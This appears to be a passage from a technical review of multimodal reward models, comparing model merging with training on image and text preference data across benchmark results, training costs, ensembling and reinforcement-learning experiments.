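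MSRL appears to be the only generative reward model published in 2026 that starts with large-scale training on text preferences. Like RoVRM, it reuses text preference data rather than the weights of a finished text reward model. Flex-Judge comes closer to reusing a finished model, because JudgeLRM-7B, a text-only judge, wrote its training examples. Ko and colleagues kept only the examples whose ratings agreed with GPT-4o's. Because Flex-Judge learns from written judgments, the two models don't need matching layers or a shared ancestor. They did have the same language backbone, which Ko and colleagues believe helped to limit forgetting. A developer with a text judge that can't be merged could try the same approach, provided the judge writes out its reasoning.

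## Comparison with training on multimodal preference data

Other teams dealt with the shortage of image preference pairs by collecting as many as they could and training on them directly, usually with some text pairs mixed in. Their results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a developer loses by merging instead.

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a reward head to a vision-language model with 7 billion weights to make IXC-2.5-Reward. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and BaseReward (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) both added a reward head to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turned the same model into a generative judge that compares two answers in writing before giving a verdict.

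*Rationale Matters* (2026) describes Proxy-GRM, a generative judge that writes its own grading criteria. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes VL-MDR, which judges separate aspects of an answer and combines the results.

### Results on VL-RewardBench

The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Both merges use Tulu-3-RM, and MSRL's overall accuracy is calculated from its category scores.

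| | Year | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, TIES | 2025 | 59.0 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| Merge, DARE with task arithmetic | 2025 | 63.4 | 68.9 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 2025 | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| R1-Reward | 2025 | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 2025 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
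| BaseReward | 2025 | 68.6 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| VL-MDR | 2026 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Proxy-GRM | 2026 | | 93.1 | | 75.2 | |
| MSRL, 8 billion weights | 2026 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | about 76.8 | 75.9 |

The TIES merge and IXC-2.5-Reward have almost the same overall accuracy, but the merge ranked about 87 more hallucination pairs correctly, while IXC-2.5-Reward ranked about 47 more general pairs and 38 more reasoning pairs correctly. IXC-2.5-Reward is 8.6 points ahead by macro average, partly because of its large lead in the small general category.

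The other trained models are clearly better than the merges. BaseReward's overall accuracy is 16 points higher than the TIES merge's, and none of the 2026 models in the table matches BaseReward. UnifiedReward-Think, an older generative model that *Rationale Matters* uses as a baseline, reached 73.8%.

The models compared here have different backbones, so these gaps don't show how much accuracy is lost by merging instead of training on multimodal preference data. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared backbones for a scoring reward model, InternVL2-8B reached 69.8% on VL-RewardBench and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 79.8%. Changing the backbone can therefore shift the score by almost as much as the whole difference between a merged model and a good trained one.

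Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the model used in the merges, was also a weaker judge before any preference training, with an overall accuracy of 42.9%, compared with 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Wang, Wang and colleagues' evaluation. From these baselines, the TIES merge gained 23 points, R1-Reward 24, Skywork-VL Reward 25 and BaseReward 34. This comparison is rough, since Ko and colleagues measured only 36.3% for the same Qwen model, perhaps because they used a different prompt.

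All four trained models from 2025 in the table learned from RLAIF-V, one of the benchmark's sources, which gives them an advantage on the hallucination pairs. R1-Reward's training set also includes data from POVID, another of the benchmark's sources. Li, Lin and colleagues used RLAIF-V only to choose the settings for their merges.

The published overall accuracies of R1-Reward and BaseReward don't match their category scores. Hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark, so the category scores should give overall accuracies of 77.2% and 86.1%, but the published figures are 71.9% and 82.2%. The lower figures would fit a test in which only about a third of the pairs concern hallucination. The developers may have assigned pairs to categories differently. If so, overall accuracy is the safer measure for comparing these two models with the merges, because it doesn't depend on the categories.

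### What the training costs

Merging needs about 500 labelled pairs and a few hours on ordinary processors. BaseReward used 2.8 million pairs and 64 H100 graphics cards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't give the training time, but they tried four learning rates before choosing one.

Good results are possible with much less training. R1-Reward used 200,000 preference pairs and trained for about 20 hours on four H800 GPUs, or about 80 GPU-hours. Skywork-VL Reward used about 190,000 pairs. IXC-2.5-Reward used more than a million, according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues, but scored lower than both in overall accuracy.

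Preparing the preference data may cost more than the computing. For Skywork-VL Reward, human annotators compared about 50,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics and science problems. For R1-Reward, GPT-4o wrote a comparison of the answers in every training pair, with up to three attempts to match the label. R1-Reward first learned to imitate these comparisons, then went through reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, for which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed.

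The reward in that last stage was

$$r = r_{\text{result}}\,(1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}},$$

where each term on the right is 0 or 1. The consistency term comes from a second model, which checks whether the written reasoning supports the verdict. In the correct format, a right verdict with matching reasoning earns 2.0, a right verdict that contradicts its own reasoning earns 1.5, and a wrong verdict earns 0.5 whether or not it is consistent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues added this check because they often saw the model argue for one answer and then choose the other. MSRL's reward doesn't include such a check.

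Generative judges such as R1-Reward also cost more to use than scoring models such as BaseReward and the merges.

The benefit of the extra computation depends on the benchmark. A plain scoring model trained on the same 200,000 pairs as R1-Reward had a macro average of 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, against 71.4% for R1-Reward. But on Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2% and BaseReward scored 72.8%, although BaseReward had 14 times as much training data. R1-Reward's largest leads were in coding (79.6% against 50.3%) and safety (99.6% against 81.5%). Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute BaseReward's lower score mainly to the lack of coding preferences in its training data.

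### Training one backbone on one dataset at a time

The best evidence on what text preferences contribute comes from an experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Before building BaseReward, they trained a separate reward model on each of eleven preference datasets, five with images and six with text only. All eleven models used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the backbone, so differences in their results come from the data.

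The table adds two benchmarks to the usual ones. MM-RLHF-Reward Bench is another test with images, and RewardBench contains only text.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With images** | | | | | |
| MMPR | 2 million | 78.7 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| R1-Reward data | 200,000 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 89.4 | 76.6 |
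| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| Omni-Align | 120,000 | 46.0 | 30.4 | 61.8 | 66.9 |
| MMIF | 22,000 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| **Text only** | | | | | |
| WildChat and other sources | 63,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| Olmo-2 | 378,000 | 59.8 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | 300,000 | 57.1 | 71.1 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | 63,000 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
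| Tulu-3 | 65,000 | 55.1 | 70.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| SHP | 348,000 | 35.9 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 66.4 |

On VL-RewardBench, the three better image datasets reached 73% to 79%, while Olmo-2 reached 59.8% and the best text dataset 65.6%. But on Multimodal RewardBench, four of the text datasets beat every image dataset, though they beat MMPR by only a point or two. A reward model can therefore learn to judge many answers about images without training on image preferences.

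The text datasets did even better on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, where five of the six beat both MMPR and RLAIF-V by at least six points. The R1-Reward data scored highest, but about half of it comes from MM-RLHF, the collection that includes the benchmark.

The choice of dataset mattered as much as whether it had images. Omni-Align and MMIF produced worse reward models than most of the text datasets on all four tests. Training on only the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest difference in quality, about a fifth of the data, gave nearly the same results as training on all of them.

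### Why the two main benchmarks disagree

VL-RewardBench consists mostly of hallucination pairs, and image preferences help most with those. The models trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR ranked 92.4% and 95.5% of the hallucination pairs correctly. The published figures for the text datasets are between 57.6% and 62.6%, but these are less reliable because the table they come from contains an error. For each text dataset, the reasoning score and the average are both equal to the mean of the other two categories. The totals in the table above don't have this problem.

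Multimodal RewardBench covers a wider range of judgments, as its categories show.

| Training data | Correctness | Preference | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Safety | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | 62.3 | 49.8 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 41.8 | 97.7 | 84.0 |
| R1-Reward data | 67.3 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 | 84.1 |
| WildChat and other sources | 68.9 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
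| Olmo-2 | 67.6 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs | 63.4 | 57.3 | 66.0 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 85.8 |
| Tulu-3 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 44.0 | 94.7 | 83.0 |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the success of the text datasets to the large amount of safety and mathematics they contain, but this is only partly right. The safety category accounts for most of the text datasets' lead over the R1-Reward data, which did much worse than chance there. But image datasets had the highest scores in both categories, with MMPR first in safety and the R1-Reward data first in mathematics.

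Training on the text datasets gave better results than training on MMPR for general preference and knowledge. On preference pairs, the model scored 49.8% after training on MMPR and 49.2% after training on RLAIF-V, no better than guessing. Training on those two datasets apparently taught the model to spot factual errors but not to judge which of two acceptable answers people prefer, a skill it can partly learn from text preferences.

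Transfer from text looks most encouraging on short visual questions, where the models trained only on text scored between 83.0% and 85.8%, as high as those trained on images. Qwen2.5-VL could already interpret images, and its new reward head could evidently use that ability after training on text alone. Confirming this would require a test without the images, since some of the made-up wrong answers may be implausible even to someone who can't see them.

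The scoring model trained on the R1-Reward data got 38.2% of safety pairs right, while R1-Reward, a generative judge trained on the same data, got 99.6%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think the generative judge draws on knowledge that the vision-language model already has. A developer who wants better safety judgments can therefore add text preferences to a scoring model's training data or switch to a generative judge.

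The VL-RewardBench column in this experiment probably contains macro averages, since the figures for the three better image datasets equal the mean of their category scores. The models trained on text preferences, excluding the one trained on SHP, scored between 55% and 66%. The eight merges that use task vectors had macro averages between 53.5% and 63.6%. The backbones differ, but training a vision-language model on text preferences and merging in a text reward model seem to produce similar scores. Most of the gap between these scores and BaseReward's is in hallucination, where image preferences are hard to replace.

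### Mixing text and image pairs

All three scoring models were trained on both image and text preference data. BaseReward's training data combine the three better image datasets with four of the text datasets: Olmo-2, Tulu-3, the clearest UltraFeedback pairs, and the pairs from WildChat and other sources. About a fifth of the 2.8 million pairs are text only. The model was trained on all the pairs in one run.

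The mixture did slightly better than any single dataset. BaseReward had a macro average of 80.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 78.7% for MMPR alone, and scored 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 71.4% for the best text datasets. Its main strength is that it does well on both tests. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't report a run on the three image datasets without the text, so the contribution of the text pairs to the final model is unknown.

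Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Skywork-VL Reward in two stages, first on image pairs and then with text pairs added at a tenth of the learning rate. They wanted the text pairs to improve the model's judgment of plain text. RoVRM uses the reverse order, with text pairs as preparation for images. About 30% of the pairs in Skywork-VL Reward's final dataset have no image. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, as it did for IXC-2.5-Reward.

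To clean the open datasets, Wang, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and doubtful labels, then trained a temporary reward model to score the rest. If a preferred answer scored low, or barely higher than the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred answer. This makes the pairs clearer, but a reward model may learn to recognize the style of a stronger model, a risk that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues described.

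Style can matter a lot to a reward model's score. In one example, Skywork-VL Reward scored two answers to a geometry question that both reach the correct area, π/4. It gave one 5.86 and the other, which repeatedly breaks off with "wait", −15.5. A preference like this doesn't depend on the picture, so a text reward model could supply it.

Zang and colleagues chose to add a reward head to a vision-language model rather than transfer a text reward model. For text, they used several safety and helpfulness datasets, UltraFeedback, and an instruction-following dataset from the Tulu 3 project. For images, they combined RLAIF-V and other open datasets with new preference pairs about documents, charts, mathematics and science. They also added pairs about videos.

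They made most of the new pairs from existing training examples for vision-language models, using the answer in each example as the preferred one. Their own model generated several other answers, and GPT-4o or an automatic check selected a worse one as the rejected answer. They discarded pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to equate length with quality.

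Training on images doesn't have to make a reward model worse at judging text. IXC-2.5-Reward scored about 88% on RewardBench, close to the 87.6% scored by InternLM2-7B-Reward, a text reward model from the same family of language models. Skywork-VL Reward reached 90.1%, three points below the best text reward models of similar size in the comparison. Neither paper reports how its model would score if trained without the text pairs. But image data alone gave at most 76.6% in the one-dataset experiment, so the text pairs were probably necessary.

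### Keeping the text reward model separate

A developer can also use a text reward model without changing its weights, by running it alongside a multimodal one. Routing sends prompts without an image to the text reward model and all other prompts to the multimodal model. Score averaging runs several reward models on the same answer and takes the mean of their scores. Neither method requires the models to come from the same base model or have matching layers, so both work when the backbones are too different to merge.

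Averaging the scores of two reward models is sensitive to their scale. Suppose a multimodal reward model gives the mangosteen answer 2.0 and the pitaya answer 0.5, while a text reward model, which doesn't receive the image, gives them 0.3 and 1.2. The averages are 1.15 and 0.85, so the correct answer, mangosteen, scores higher. If the text reward model's scores were three times as large, the averages would be 1.45 and 2.05, and pitaya would score higher.

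Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested averaging with two multimodal reward models trained on the BaseReward data and then added a text reward model built from the language model Qwen3-8B.

| | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9 | 90.6 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.9 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
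| Average of the two | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| with the text reward model added | 83.4 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 88.3 | 77.1 |

Averaging the two multimodal models raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 3.5 points. On Multimodal RewardBench and the two text benchmarks, the average was slightly worse than the better of the two models. Weighting each model by its accuracy on 1,000 validation pairs did no better overall than a plain average.

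Adding the text reward model improved the scores on both text benchmarks but left the scores on all three image benchmarks unchanged. Including a third model's scores on thousands of image questions would very likely have changed at least one result, so the text reward model was presumably used only on the text questions. In that case, the last row shows the benefit of routing, and averaging a text reward model's scores into judgments about images remains untested.

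The combined BaseReward model in the published results uses a different pair of models, built from Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It reached 84.4% overall accuracy and a macro average of 82.9% on VL-RewardBench, about two points more than BaseReward alone, but used twice the computation.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend routing for another reason. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all seven datasets and another on only the four text datasets, and found that adding the image pairs did not improve results on text benchmarks. Two ordinary language models trained on the same text did better than both versions. They conclude that developers should train a separate text reward model, and note that MiMo-VL's developers also use one reward model for text and another for images.

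That advice may not hold for every model. Skywork-VL Reward has the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone and scored 90.1% on RewardBench, higher than Zhang, Yang and colleagues' ensemble, which includes a dedicated text reward model. One model may be enough if it is trained on good enough text pairs. Routing best suits a developer who already has a strong text reward model and enough memory to run both models.

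However, routing doesn't transfer any text preferences to questions about images. A developer who wants the text reward model to improve judgments on those questions still has to merge it, average its scores or train on text preferences.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Trained reward models have also been used successfully for reinforcement learning, a test that nobody has reported for the merged models. Zang and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward to train their vision-language model this way. The vision-language model's score on WildVision, a set of questions from real users, rose from 37.5 to 74.6, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A large model grades the WildVision answers, and they warn that such graders overrate long answers. When they removed the length filter from the reward model's training data, benchmark scores rose further.

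Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with several kinds of reward. The table shows three of their nine tests. LLaVA-Wild and WildVision measure conversation quality, and MathVista measures visual mathematics.

| Reward | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Exact match with the known answer | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
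| BaseReward | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| BaseReward with exact match | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

BaseReward improved conversation but not mathematics, while checking for the known answer improved mathematics but not conversation. Combining the two gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one and $\sigma(r)$ otherwise, where $r$ is the BaseReward score and $\sigma(r)$ is between 0 and 1. The combination was best or tied for best on all three tests.

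These results suggest pairing a merged reward model with a program that checks answers. If the program can check the answers to most questions, the reward model only has to judge the rest, and its errors do less damage. However, a wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 5 earns 0.993, almost as much as a correct one. Merging can raise scores by several points, as the TIES merge with Tulu-3-RM did in the banana example, so a developer would have to rescale the merged model's scores before using them.

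### The missing comparison

None of the papers described here compares merging and training on the same backbone. Li, Lin and colleagues didn't train a reward model from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and the papers on trained models don't include a merged one. The 16-point gap between BaseReward and the best merge therefore reflects differences in method, backbone and data, and it isn't known how much each contributes.

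The most useful experiment would vary the number of image pairs. A developer could add a new reward head to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, train separate versions on 500, 5,000 and 80,000 pairs, and compare each with the merges. At 500 pairs, both methods would use the same labels, and merging would probably do better. Developers could use the number of pairs at which training overtakes merging to decide when merging is worth considering. RoVRM's success with 5,000 image pairs suggests this number could be fairly low, at least for a model that has already learned from text.

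A third version could start from the merged weights and train on the same pairs. If it needed fewer pairs than a model with a new reward head, merging would help even developers who plan to train. Multimodal RewardBench would be a better test than VL-RewardBench because RLAIF-V data would give less of an advantage on it.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues had nearly everything needed for a similar experiment with Qwen models. They trained a Qwen2.5 language model and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same text preferences, and also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image preferences. Merging the trained language model into a Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no preference training would show how merging compares with both kinds of training. It would also show whether a reward model still works after being merged with a backbone that has been retrained on images.
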